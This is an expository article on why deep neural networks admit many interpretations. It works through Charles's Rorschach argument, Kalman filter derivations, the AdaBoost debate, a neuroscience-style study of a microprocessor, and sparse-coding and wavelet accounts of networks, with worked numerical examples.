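# Why deep neural networks admit many interpretations, and how the choice of analysis shapes what researchers conclude

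## Neural networks, and the argument that they fit many interpretations

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions, that a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. These networks label images, translate between languages and, as large language models, write text and code. Researchers can record every number inside them at every step, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) admit in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that no unified scientific framework explains why or how they work.

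Many partial accounts exist instead. A signal-processing engineer may describe a network as a method for finding sparse representations of data, a physicist as a large collection of interacting units, and an information theorist as a channel that discards most of its input. Each of these is a frame, meaning a set of concepts and tools, usually taken from one field, for describing a network. An explanation is a specific claim, made within a frame, about what a network computes or why it works. In 2018 the neuroscience and signal-processing researcher Adam Charles suggested that the only obvious limit on the number of such interpretations is the reader's background.

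### Layers, parameters and training

The simplest design, the feedforward network, passes numbers through a series of layers. Layer i takes the list of numbers xᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes

xᵢ = f(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Wᵢ is a table of weights with one row for each unit in the layer, bᵢ is a list of offsets (biases), one per unit, and f is a fixed function applied to each unit separately. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and its bias, and applies f to get its activation. A common choice of f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits f.

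For example, a layer might have two units, A and B, and receive the input (1, 2). Unit A has weights 1 and −1 and bias 0. Its sum is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Unit B has weights 0.5 and 1 and bias −1. Its sum is 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The layer's output is (0, 1.5). If a final unit has weight 2 on both activations and bias 0, the network's output is 3. For the input (2, 1), A and B both have activation 1, and the network's output is 4.

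Without the function f, a second layer would only take weighted sums of weighted sums, which a single layer could do. With ReLU, each unit is active for some inputs and outputs zero for others, so a stack of layers can compute a function that bends in a great many places.

This toy network has six weights and three biases, so nine parameters in all. Its designer fixes the architecture (how many layers, how many units, which f), and each setting of the nine parameters then defines one function. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, treat networks as a "parameterized function class". Networks are also called function approximators because people can fit their parameters to imitate many different input-output rules. By the universal approximation theorem, even a network with one hidden layer can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a closed, bounded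 region, if the layer has enough units.

Petersen and Zech point out that different parameters can produce the same function. Knowing a network's function is therefore not enough to determine what happens inside it. In the toy network, for example, doubling unit B's weights and bias and halving the weight that the final unit gives B doubles B's activation but leaves the output unchanged for every input.

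Training searches for parameters that give a low loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the known answers to a set of examples. If the right output for (1, 2) is 4 and the toy network gives 3, the squared error is 1. Gradient descent uses the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. For the final weight on B, the rate is 2 × (3 − 4) × 1.5 = −3, so raising that weight lowers the loss. Subtracting 0.1 times the rate takes the weight from 2 to 2.3, and this change alone would bring the output to 3.45. The final weight on A doesn't change, because A's value was zero and changing its weight would have made no difference. In practice, a computer uses backpropagation to find these rates for all the parameters at once, averages them over many examples and repeats the step many times. Because nobody chooses the final values by hand, researchers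 have to work out afterwards what they do.

### Three different questions

People who analyse networks are often not asking the same thing. Their work addresses at least three questions:

1. What does a particular trained network compute?
2. What can networks of a given design compute, whatever their parameters?
3. Why does training find solutions that work on new data?

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the parts and steps inside a trained network that produce its behaviour, belongs with the first. The universal approximation theorem belongs with the second. It guarantees that good parameters exist, but it doesn't provide a method for finding them or ensure that a network fitted to a thousand examples will handle the next one. The last question contains two puzzles. Petersen and Zech explain that the loss of a deep network is typically not convex, so gradient descent could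 get stuck at a poor solution. They add that successful networks typically have more parameters than training examples, which makes the classical bounds on error void.

A neural network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the correct labels in CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with random ones and trained an image classifier on the result without changing the training settings. The network fitted the random labels perfectly, but its error on new images was 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The same design trained in the same way does well on new images when the labels are real, so its capacity to fit data cannot explain its success.

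*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment is evidence against the idea that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the family of functions. A procedure confined to simple functions would have failed to fit random labels, and its training error would have been high. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a very flexible family is harmless as long as it comes with a soft preference for simpler functions among those that fit the data, and that long-standing theory can describe this for many kinds of model, not only networks. Researchers disagree about where such a preference would come from. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) recounts two sets of experiments that compared gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws parameters at random until a draw fits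 the training data. One team found that the guessed networks did about as well on new data as those trained by gradient descent, and the other found that they did worse.

Charles similarly sorts the theoretical literature into analyses that show a network carrying out a known mathematical task, analyses of what any such sequence of functions can and cannot do, and analyses of the training algorithms. This matters for his argument because two accounts that address different questions are not alternatives to each other.

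### Charles's argument

*Interpreting Deep Learning: The Machine Learning Rorschach Test?* (Charles, 2018) presents the longer version of the argument. *SIAM News*, the newspaper of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, printed a short version the same year.

Charles starts with a list of 22 kinds of analysis and describes it as non-exhaustive. Several entries are frames in the full sense, treating networks as wavelet transforms, hierarchical kernel machines or, in certain limits, Gaussian processes. The physics entry alone covers renormalization, statistical mechanics and quantum entanglement. Other entries are more like single techniques, such as influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it, or experiments borrowed from psychology. Anyone can check the references to confirm that these kinds of analysis exist. But the entries address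 all three questions between them, so the count overstates how many accounts compete. For example, a limit on training speed and a claim that the layers compute a wavelet transform may both be true.

Charles writes that physics-based interpretations of neural networks come from researchers with a physics background, and that connections to sparsity and wavelets come from researchers known for their contributions to those fields. Charles compares this to a Rorschach test, in which the subject says what an ambiguous ink blot looks like, and both the answer and the reasoning behind it count.

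Charles generalises from examples and offers no tally, but researchers could test the claim by classifying a large sample of theory papers by the frame they use and by what their authors had studied. *The rise and rise of interdisciplinary research* (Hazra et al., 2019) did something related with citations from 1995 to 2017 and found growing interest in machine learning among physicists and mathematicians. This shows specialists arriving from outside, but not which frames they brought.

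Individual cases are mixed. Charles himself fits the pattern fairly well. His doctorate focused on signal processing, and the one derivation he works through in detail maps a network onto an algorithm for finding sparse representations. A paper on his own physics list may be an exception. In *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement*, Levine, Yakira and colleagues (2017) show that a certain type of convolutional network has the same mathematical structure as the wave function of many quantum particles, yet all four authors give computer-science addresses. An address is weak evidence of training, so this case needs further checking.

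Even if the correlation is real, it would not establish that researchers project their training onto networks, since a physicist may be best placed to recognise a physical structure that is there. Levine and colleagues used such a structure to derive how the number of channels in each layer limits the correlations a network can represent, and then ran experiments on more ordinary networks. The ink-blot comparison is also imperfect, because a blot has no correct reading, whereas a network computes a definite function by definite steps, so some explanations of it must be wrong.

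Charles argues that this diversity of interpretations is unsurprising because networks are arbitrary function approximators, and particular choices of weights and nonlinearities let them adapt to various narratives. This conjecture is incomplete because flexibility is a property of the family of functions, and a trained network is one member of that family, with its parameters fixed. A flexible family could easily contain one network that performs sparse coding and another that computes a wavelet transform, but that doesn't readily explain why a single trained network should fit both descriptions. To test the stronger claim that a single network fits many interpretations, researchers would have to hold one network fixed and count how many incompatible explanations pass the same checks.

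Charles partly undercuts the previous step of the argument by conceding that simple algorithms also have several interpretations. His example is the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity over time. The filter is not a general function approximator, so flexibility cannot be the only reason an algorithm has several interpretations. Charles argues that the filter differs from networks because it consists of a handful of operations that people completely understand, so anyone can validate each interpretation of it. Evidence could also bear on this claim, because researchers may or may not find ways to check interpretations of networks.

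Charles concludes that researchers should separate universal results, "invariant to the analysis perspective", from results that hold only for a particular network configuration. He cites the dispute over the information bottleneck as a sign that the debate has begun. The contrast is slightly loose, because a result can be both. The toy network above turns (1, 2) into 3 in every frame, but that result is also specific to one configuration. Still, the main point is clear enough. A result worth relying on should hold when the frame changes. Charles hopes that large networks yield many interesting results of that sort, but he does not show that they do.

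### Many frames as an asset

Vicente (2019) covered much of the same ground a year later in *The many faces of deep learning* and welcomed the variety of interpretations. Vicente, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Tartu, describes feedforward networks in seven frames (topological, metric, informational, causal, physical, computational and neuroscientific) and compares this to collecting several proofs of one theorem, each of which improves our understanding of the same object.

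Sometimes this works as claimed. In the topological frame, the data form a cloud of points, and each layer stretches, shifts and folds the cloud until the classes are separated. In the informational frame, a layer that sends two different inputs to the same output has discarded whatever distinguished them. The two-unit layer from earlier both folds the cloud and discards information, since it turns (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) into (0, 1.5). Vicente remarks that folding a dimension away is the geometric counterpart of discarding information. The two frames agree because they describe the same operation, which a reader can check by hand.

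In harder cases, even a single frame can offer more than one explanation. Adversarial examples are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a network misclassify them. Vicente gives two possible topological explanations. Layers that are almost linear may amplify small differences in certain directions, or the repeated stretching and folding may make outputs sensitive to tiny changes, as in chaotic systems. Adding frames does not help decide between these explanations.

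The comparison with proofs also assumes a good deal, because every proof of a theorem establishes the same statement and mathematicians can check each one separately. Vicente collects what he calls intuitions, and he grants that mathematicians are right to say that nobody really knows why deep learning works so well. His causal frame mostly describes what networks fail to learn from passive observation. So the seven frames do not yet show the convergence Charles was asking for, because they do not establish a common theorem.

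Researchers still hold both attitudes. Simon and colleagues judge the statistical, information-theoretic, physical and neuroscientific approaches, among others, "essentially all complementary", because each either seeks a theory of how training unfolds or would benefit from one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that one phenomenon may admit "several incompatible idealizations". For instance, a theorem that assumes a network's internal features barely change during training may explain why very wide networks converge, but not how networks acquire features. If Zhao is right, anyone who calls two frames complementary has to show that they are in the particular case. Evidence on whether they are comes from comparison with simple algorithms, mathematical derivations, theorems, measurements, controlled experiments on small networks, studies of pretrained language models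 and philosophical argument.

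## Simple algorithms: several derivations of one known procedure

Charles's contrast between networks and simple algorithms rests on the Kalman filter, an example readers can check with a little arithmetic. The filter tracks a changing quantity, such as the position of a projectile. According to *A Fresh Look at the Kalman Filter* (Humpherys, Redd and West, 2012), an engineering journal rejected one of Rudolf Kalman's early papers because a referee thought the result could not be true. The filter won acceptance when it worked in the Apollo missions' navigation systems.

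### One update, derived three ways

At each time step, the filter predicts the current value from its previous estimate and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. Suppose the prediction is 10 and has an error variance (average squared error) of 4. A sensor then reads 13, with an error variance of 2. The filter moves its estimate towards the reading by some fraction K of the gap, called the gain:

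new estimate = 10 + K × (13 − 10)

One way to find K is the orthogonality principle, which requires the error left after the correction to be uncorrelated with the gap between the reading and the prediction. If the two were correlated, the gap would contain information that the filter had not used. The gap is the sum of the prediction's error and the sensor's error, which are uncorrelated with each other. The remaining error is (1 − K) times the prediction's error minus K times the sensor's. The covariance between the remaining error and the gap is 4(1 − K) − 2K, which is zero when K = 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3. The new estimate is therefore 10 + 2 = 12, with variance (1 − 2/3) × 4 = 4/3.

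Bayesian maximum a posteriori estimation looks for the most probable value instead. The prior belief is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on 10 with variance 4, and the probability of the reading follows another Gaussian with variance 2. Multiplying the two curves and taking logarithms turns the search into minimising

(x − 10)²/4 + (x − 13)²/2

The slope of this expression is (x − 10)/2 + (x − 13), which is zero at x = 12. The product of the two curves is also a Gaussian, with variance 4/3.

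Recursive least squares treats 10 and 13 as two conflicting answers and weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The precisions add up to 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, so the combined variance is 4/3. The weighted average is (10/4 + 13/2) ÷ (3/4) = 12. The method is recursive because the next update needs only the 12 and the 3/4, not the old readings. Humpherys and colleagues obtain the same result from a single step of Newton's method, which uses a function's slope and curvature to jump to its minimum. Half of the expression above has slope −3/2 at x = 10 and curvature 3/4 everywhere, so the step is 2, which moves x from 10 to 12.

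Least squares and the Bayesian method minimise the same expression here, but the expression means something different in each. Shimkin (2016), in *Derivations of the Discrete-Time Kalman Filter*, separates the assumptions behind each derivation. The orthogonality derivation needs only second moments (variances and correlations), and it guarantees the smallest mean squared error among linear rules. If the noise is Gaussian, no nonlinear rule does better either. The least-squares version needs no probability model. An engineer could choose the 4 and the 2 simply as weights, in which case 4/3 is the inverse of a curvature, with no guarantee about the size of the error.

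The difference matters once the Gaussian assumption fails. Suppose the true value can only be 8 or 12, with equal odds. The mean is still 10 and the variance 4, so the filter's calculation doesn't change. After a reading of 11, the filter gives 10.67. This is the best estimate a linear rule can give on average, but it is not a possible value. If the sensor's noise is Gaussian, the odds under Bayes's rule are about 7 to 1 in favour of 12.

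The derivations also extend to different cases. Shimkin uses the orthogonality principle to cover cases where system noise is correlated with sensor noise. He also notes that least squares still gives the most probable path when the system evolves nonlinearly, although that path may no longer be the average one. Humpherys and colleagues use Newton's method to derive the extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear systems, and smoothing, which revises estimates of past states as new readings arrive.

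Charles is right about this example, because anyone can verify that the derivations of the Kalman filter lead to the same procedure. *A Step by Step Mathematical Derivation and Tutorial on Kalman Filters* (Masnadi-Shirazi, Masnadi-Shirazi and Dastgheib, 2019) gives every line of the orthogonal and Bayesian versions. The history also fits his remark about backgrounds, since different training led to different derivations of the same algorithm. Pollock, who compares the filter with older regression methods, writes that its core is a recursive least-squares algorithm due to Gauss and Plackett. Kalman seems not to have known their work and used projections in an abstract space instead.

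However, checking a derivation does not show that its assumptions hold. As Shimkin points out, the filter's variances do not depend on the measurements. If the sensor had read 40 instead of 13, all three derivations would have given an estimate of 30, still with a variance of 4/3, even though a reading 30 above the prediction suggests that something is wrong with the model.

### AdaBoost and the dispute over why it works

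The Kalman filter is an easy case because its guarantees follow by proof from stated assumptions. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1996, takes only a few lines of code, but researchers have disagreed about why it does so well on new data. It sorts examples into two classes, labelled −1 and +1, by combining many simple classifiers in a weighted vote. Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, set out the steps:

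1. Give every training example the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Fit a simple classifier g to the weighted examples, and let ε be the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give g a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weights of the misclassified examples by e^α and the others by e^−α, then rescale them to add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2. The final prediction is the sign of F(x), the sum of all the votes αg(x).

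For example, if the first classifier misclassifies two of ten examples, ε is 0.2 and α is ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. The weights of the two misclassified examples double, and the other eight weights halve. After rescaling, those two examples have half of the total weight, so getting them right greatly reduces the next classifier's weighted error.

AdaBoost often keeps improving on new data long after it has classified every training example correctly. This is surprising because each round makes the combined classifier more complicated, and complicated classifiers tend to overfit: they fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new examples. Neural networks with more parameters than training examples present a similar puzzle.

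In 1998 Schapire, Freund and two colleagues offered an explanation based on margins. The margin of an example is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the share for the wrong one. If classifiers with 80% of the vote are right, the margin is 0.6. The theory's bound on the error on new data depends on the margins, the number of training examples and the complexity of the simple classifiers, but not on the number of rounds. AdaBoost tends to keep increasing the margins after the training error reaches zero, so further rounds can help.

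In 2000, Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani explained AdaBoost statistically. They showed that each round reduces the exponential loss, the sum of e^(−yF(x)) over the training examples, where y is the correct label. The ideal F for this loss is half the logarithm of the odds that the label is +1, which links AdaBoost to logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. Bühlmann and Hothorn credit the work with helping to connect boosting to the general framework of statistical estimation.

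The statistical account also led to practical advice, which Mease and Wyner tested on simulated data. Each example consisted of 20 random numbers between 0 and 1. The label was +1 with probability 0.9 if the first five numbers added up to more than 2.5, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, so no classifier could have an error below 10%. The advice for a rule like this, which adds up separate contributions, was to use stumps (decision trees with a single split) because larger trees would overfit. With 200 training examples and 1,000 rounds, the stumps overfitted instead, and trees with eight end points had a lower error in 96 of 100 repetitions.

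They also found that after only ten rounds with the larger trees, AdaBoost's implied probabilities were almost all above 0.99 or below 0.01, although every true probability was 0.1 or 0.9. The exponential loss on new data rose throughout the 1,000 rounds while the classification error fell. So in this case, at least, good probability estimates cannot explain why AdaBoost classified well.

In one of six replies that the journal printed, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani denied that their account implied several of the rules that Mease and Wyner had tested. They reran the main experiment with shrinkage, which multiplies each vote by a small constant such as 0.1, and stumps with shrinkage did best. They admitted that they were not sure why larger trees beat stumps without it. Mease and Wyner answered that the stumps kept their advantage only if the algorithm stopped before about 600 rounds, and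 that the larger trees without shrinkage were the only version that didn't overfit.

Other replies questioned how far the simulations generalise. Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu designed a model that suited the statistical account better and found, in a single run, that stumps outperformed larger trees. When Mease and Wyner averaged 100 runs of that model, the larger trees had the lower error after 1,000 rounds. Peter Bickel and Ya'acov Ritov produced a two-dimensional example in which AdaBoost began to overfit after a few dozen rounds. To their surprise, adding eight irrelevant variables removed the overfitting. Mease and Wyner took this as support for their view that overfitting mostly affects problems with very few dimensions.

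Freund and Schapire raised a more basic objection to the idea that AdaBoost succeeds by minimising its loss. If F classifies every training example correctly, multiplying it by a large enough number brings its exponential loss as close to zero as one likes without changing any of its predictions, so a low loss is no evidence of how well F will do on new data. They argued that margins explain the main experiment, since larger trees produce larger margins. But the mathematician Kristin Bennett measured the margins and found that they did not predict whether stumps or larger trees would do better when the labels contained no noise. Stumps had the lower error in 81 of 100 repetitions of that experiment, although their margins were smaller in the run she examined.

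Andreas Buja and Werner Stuetzle favoured another explanation, in which later rounds average out the erratic behaviour of individual trees. They cited an experiment in which Wyner doubled every α. In the example above, this would multiply the weights of the misclassified examples by 4 and the others by 1/4, so the total before rescaling would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. The exponential loss changes in proportion to this total, so it never falls. The altered algorithm still performed about as well as the original on average. This is strong evidence that reducing the loss isn't essential, at least with large trees, but it doesn't establish that averaging is the right explanation. Buja and Stuetzle acknowledged that nobody yet had a theory of the averaging.

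Everyone in this exchange agreed on what AdaBoost computes, because the algorithm is simple. They disagreed about why it works on new data, which depends on the data as well as the algorithm. Simplicity also made experiments on this question easy to run, but twelve years after AdaBoost appeared, the experts still had no agreed answer. Freund and Schapire called the theories "largely complementary". That seems too generous where the theories lead to opposite advice about tree size, although these conflicts also allowed Mease and Wyner to test them.

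### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

People who study a system with the wrong methods can also reach wrong conclusions about it, even when its designers understand it fully. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers know what each part of the chip does. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends signals that make other parts carry out operations such as adding numbers or storing results. The simulation tracked 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

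Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing each transistor permanently on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped every game for 1,560. Another 186 were necessary for just one game, so a researcher might conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*. That would be a mistake, even though the measurement was correct, because these transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not.

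Several other methods also found patterns that looked meaningful:

| Method | Finding | Comparison with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Relating a transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong relationships for a few transistors | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
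| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms that resemble brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Influences between regions, some of them real | For *Pitfall*, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Summarising all activity with six signals | Matches to the clock and to the switch between reading and writing | The matches are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

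Jonas and Kording could tell the sound findings from the misleading ones only because they knew the chip's design. Without that knowledge, the relationship between a transistor and brightness would have looked like a discovery, since neuroscientists treat similar relationships in neurons as clues to what the neurons do.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains are noisier than microprocessors, work far more in parallel and came about through evolution. But they argue that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, because it is deterministic, has one kind of component and allows any experiment. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses some supporting evidence from neuroscience, in which Granger causality failed on neural circuits because of the mechanisms that keep the circuits working when their properties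 change. Still, a method's failure on a chip cannot show that it fails on brains, where nearby cells may share a function more often than nearby transistors do.

The choice of experiments is a more serious limitation. Starting a game uses many operations, and Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have been much more informative if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was running. A neuroscientist who found a transistor that seemed to matter only for *Donkey Kong* might well have tested a fourth game next. Jonas and Kording also judged for themselves whether an explanation was satisfying, and they chose to use six summary signals because that number gave the most interpretable results. Their study is therefore good evidence that these methods can produce convincing but misleading findings, but weaker evidence that a persistent researcher could not have corrected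 them.

Jonas and Kording mention artificial neural networks as another system that scientists are trying to reverse-engineer. Researchers can experiment on a network as freely as on the simulated chip, but they usually have no design to consult. If they find a unit that only one behaviour needs, they cannot look up whether it is specific to that behaviour or part of a general-purpose component, like the chip's adder. In very small networks, they can instead enumerate the possible explanations.

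## Networks described as sparse coding and as wavelet transforms

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction from reverse engineering, by starting with an algorithm they already understand and looking for the formula of a network layer among its steps. Two such algorithms come from signal processing: sparse coding, which rebuilds a signal from a few items in a large dictionary of patterns, and the wavelet transform, which measures how strongly the signal varies at each position and scale. Both include steps very close to a layer's formula, but this does not show that trained networks behave like either algorithm.

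### Sparse coding, step by step

Let y be a signal, such as the pixel values of a small image patch. The columns of a matrix A are the dictionary's patterns, called atoms, and the list z gives the amount of each atom. Sparse coding looks for the z that minimises

½‖y − Az‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute amounts.

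A standard algorithm alternates two moves. It first takes a gradient step on the reconstruction error, which changes z to z + Aᵀ(y − Az). Each atom's amount changes by its overlap with the part of the signal that z has not yet reconstructed. The algorithm then applies the penalty by replacing each entry v with the number u that minimises ½(u − v)² + λ|u|. For positive u the slope of this expression is u − v + λ, which is zero at u = v − λ. The second move therefore pulls every entry towards zero by λ and sets entries smaller than λ to exactly zero. This operation is the soft threshold, S, and the whole iteration is

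zₜ₊₁ = S(zₜ + Aᵀ(y − Azₜ)) = S((I − AᵀA)zₜ + Aᵀy)

where I is the identity matrix. The right-hand form is the layer formula, with weights I − AᵀA, bias Aᵀy and S in place of f. Running the loop ten times is the same computation as passing numbers through ten layers, and engineers call this unrolling. Charles prints the weights as AᵀA + I. The sign matters. With a single atom A = 1, a signal of 3 and a penalty of 1, the correct formula gives 2 at every step, while the misprinted one gives 2, 6, 14 and so on without limit.

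If the amounts cannot be negative, the soft threshold becomes max(v − λ, 0). Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016) point out in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* that this is exactly ReLU with a bias of −λ. For example, when the dictionary is the identity matrix, the input is (3, 0.5) and the penalty λ is 1, the output is (2, 0).

Overlapping atoms make the problem harder. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with inner product 0.8, and the signal is (3, 0). Starting from zero with a penalty of 1, the first layer gives (2, 1.4), because the second atom also resembles the signal. The weights I − AᵀA put −0.8 between the two units, so each one suppresses the other. The values oscillate for a few layers and settle at the seventh on (2, 0), the right answer. A single layer with this penalty picks both atoms because its units do not interact.

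The unrolled network uses the same weights in every layer, and its bias Aᵀy depends on the input, so the signal enters again at every layer. The derivation proves that this network does sparse coding, but it does not cover an ordinary network, whose layers have different weights and in which only the first layer receives the input.

### Training the unrolled network

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, turned the unrolled network into a practical tool. They started from a version of the iteration that divides the gradient step and the threshold by a constant L, larger than the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, so that the steps do not overshoot. They fixed the number of steps, then used backpropagation to train the two matrices and the thresholds. The training target was the optimal code for each input, which they had computed with a slower conventional algorithm.

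They tested the result on 10 × 10 patches of photographs. With 100 atoms, the trained network's squared error after one iteration was 1.5, compared with 21 for FISTA, an accelerated version of the standard loop. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match the network, and 35 with 400 atoms.

The size of this gain is surprising because, as Moreau and Bruna (2016) note, FISTA is optimal within a broad class of general-purpose methods. But those methods do not use the structure of the particular problem or the kind of data it involves, whereas Gregor and LeCun trained their network for only one dictionary and one type of input. They warn that the network may not converge to the true code if it is run for more steps than it was trained for. The learned matrices also need not equal Aᵀ/L and I − AᵀA/L for any dictionary, so training weakened the network's connection to the derivation while making it a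 faster sparse coder.

This network computes sparse codes because its designers trained it to. An image classifier isn't trained to produce them, and it may classify well without accurate codes. In a related experiment on handwritten digits, Gregor and LeCun fed codes from a learned version of another algorithm, coordinate descent, to a simple classifier. The error rate was 1.42% with codes from ten learned steps and 1.33% with fully converged codes, a difference they consider insignificant. Even with no steps beyond the first layer, the error rate was only 1.66%.

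### Do ordinary convolutional networks do sparse coding?

Papyan and colleagues make a bolder claim, that the ordinary forward pass of a convolutional network is already a sparse coding algorithm. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image. In their model, an image x is a sum of a few atoms from a dictionary D₁. The list of amounts is itself a sum of a few atoms from a second dictionary D₂, and so on, so that deeper layers describe larger structures, which they call molecules. A simple way to recover the amounts is to compare the signal with every atom, apply a threshold and repeat the procedure on the result. For two layers with non-negative amounts, this gives

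ReLU(D₂ᵀ ReLU(D₁ᵀx − β₁) − β₂)

which is the forward pass of a two-layer convolutional network without pooling (the merging of neighbouring values).

They then prove when the procedure finds the right atoms. The condition depends on the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length 1. At each layer, the number of active atoms that overlap any one small patch must be less than

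½(1 + r/μ) − e/(μm)

Here m is the largest amount, r is the ratio of the smallest non-zero amount to the largest, and e is the error from the previous layer. If this holds and the thresholds are suitable, every layer identifies exactly the right atoms and the error in their amounts stays within a known bound.

The two overlapping atoms from earlier illustrate the guarantee. Their coherence is 0.8, so without noise the limit is ½(1 + 1/0.8) = 1.125, which allows one active atom. Comparing the signal (3, 0) with the atoms gives (3, 2.4), which a threshold of 2.5 turns into (0.5, 0). This picks the right atom but gives its amount as 0.5 instead of 3, an error of 2.5, which equals the bound in the theorem.

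In practice the condition is strict. With a coherence of 0.1 and no incoming error, it allows up to five active atoms per patch if all the amounts are equal, but only one if the smallest is a quarter of the largest. An incoming error of 45% of the largest amount rules out any active atoms. Each layer also adds its threshold to the error bound, so the condition is harder to meet in deeper layers.

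The theorem does not quite apply to standard networks either, because it assumes a two-sided soft threshold, which keeps large negative values, whereas ReLU sets all negative values to zero. Papyan and colleagues show that non-negative coefficients can represent any signal if the dictionary also includes the negative of every atom. But an atom and its negative have a coherence of 1, so the condition as stated would allow no active atoms.

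Papyan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their model describes which signals belong to a convolutional network, because a network performs the same arithmetic on any input, whether or not the input is a sum of a few atoms. They checked the theory on signals they had constructed to satisfy its assumptions, and ordinary training does not enforce low coherence. Their analysis also favours a hard threshold, which does not shrink the amounts it keeps, over the soft one that corresponds to ReLU. They suggest that practitioners may use ReLU anyway because a hard threshold makes training more difficult. That is plausible, but it means that the sparse coding frame alone does not explain why ReLU is the standard choice.

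### White-box transformers

Yi Ma and his colleagues have instead designed networks to fit the frame. They work on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, which represents an input as a set of tokens (one list of numbers for each piece of a text or image) and uses an operation called attention to move information between them. In 2023 the group introduced CRATE, a "white-box" transformer whose layers they derived from a single type of objective. The objective uses the coding rate, an estimate of the number of bits needed to describe the tokens to a given precision ε:

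R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZZᵀ)

where the n columns of Z are the tokens and d is the length of each. The objective rewards tokens that are varied as a whole, that compress well when projected onto a few learned subspaces, and that have few non-zero entries.

Each CRATE layer has two halves. The first takes an approximate gradient step that compresses the tokens within the subspaces, and the resulting formula resembles attention. The second takes one step of non-negative sparse coding, using the current tokens as both the signal and the starting point. In trained models, the group found that compression and sparsity mostly improved from layer to layer, as intended.

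The sparse coding step is exact, but the attention step depends on approximations. Every layer also learns its own subspaces and dictionary, so the whole stack does not minimise one fixed function. Training uses an ordinary task, such as classifying images.

The first CRATE models performed almost as well as standard vision transformers. In 2024, a scaled-up version correctly classified 83.2% of images on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a larger model reached 85.1%. Some of the gain came from using a separate matrix to turn the sparse codes back into tokens, which departs from the derivation. The group later rewrote the rate objective in another form and derived a different kind of attention, which never compares pairs of tokens and whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. These models are good evidence that a network designed to fit the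 sparse-coding description can perform well, but much weaker evidence about standard transformers, particularly since the same approach leads to more than one kind of attention.

### The scattering transform

Stéphane Mallat, a mathematician known for his work on wavelets, took the opposite approach to the filters and did not train them at all. As Papyan and colleagues describe it, his scattering transform replaces the learned filters of a convolutional network with predefined wavelets. A wavelet is a short, localised wave, and stretching, rotating and shifting one wavelet produces the whole set of filters. The transform has four steps:

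1. Filter the signal with each wavelet.
2. Take the modulus (absolute value) of every result.
3. Average each result over a window, and keep the averages as features.
4. Filter the unaveraged results of step 2 with the wavelets again, and repeat.

A toy example shows why the modulus matters. A filter that subtracts from each number the one before it, treating the signal as a loop, turns (0, 4, 0, 0) into (0, 4, −4, 0). The average of the result is zero, as it would be for any signal. Taking the modulus before averaging gives (0, 4, 4, 0), whose average is 2, and this average stays the same if the spike shifts along the loop. The same steps give 1 for the signal (2, 2, 0, 0), so they distinguish two signals whose plain averages are both 1. Averaging still loses information about position, and the second round of filtering recovers part of it.

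Mallat proved in 2012 that the features are also stable when a deformation moves each point of the signal slightly. For suitable wavelets and moderate deformations, the features change by at most a constant times the size of the signal times the sum of three quantities: the largest displacement divided by the width of the averaging window, the largest local stretching, and a measure of how abruptly the stretching varies. The frequency strengths given by a Fourier transform also stay the same when a signal shifts, but they lack this stability. Stretching a signal by 1% moves a component at 1,000 hertz by about 10 hertz, which may be enough to separate a narrow peak completely from its original position. Wavelets cover wider bands at high frequencies, so the original and stretched versions still overlap.

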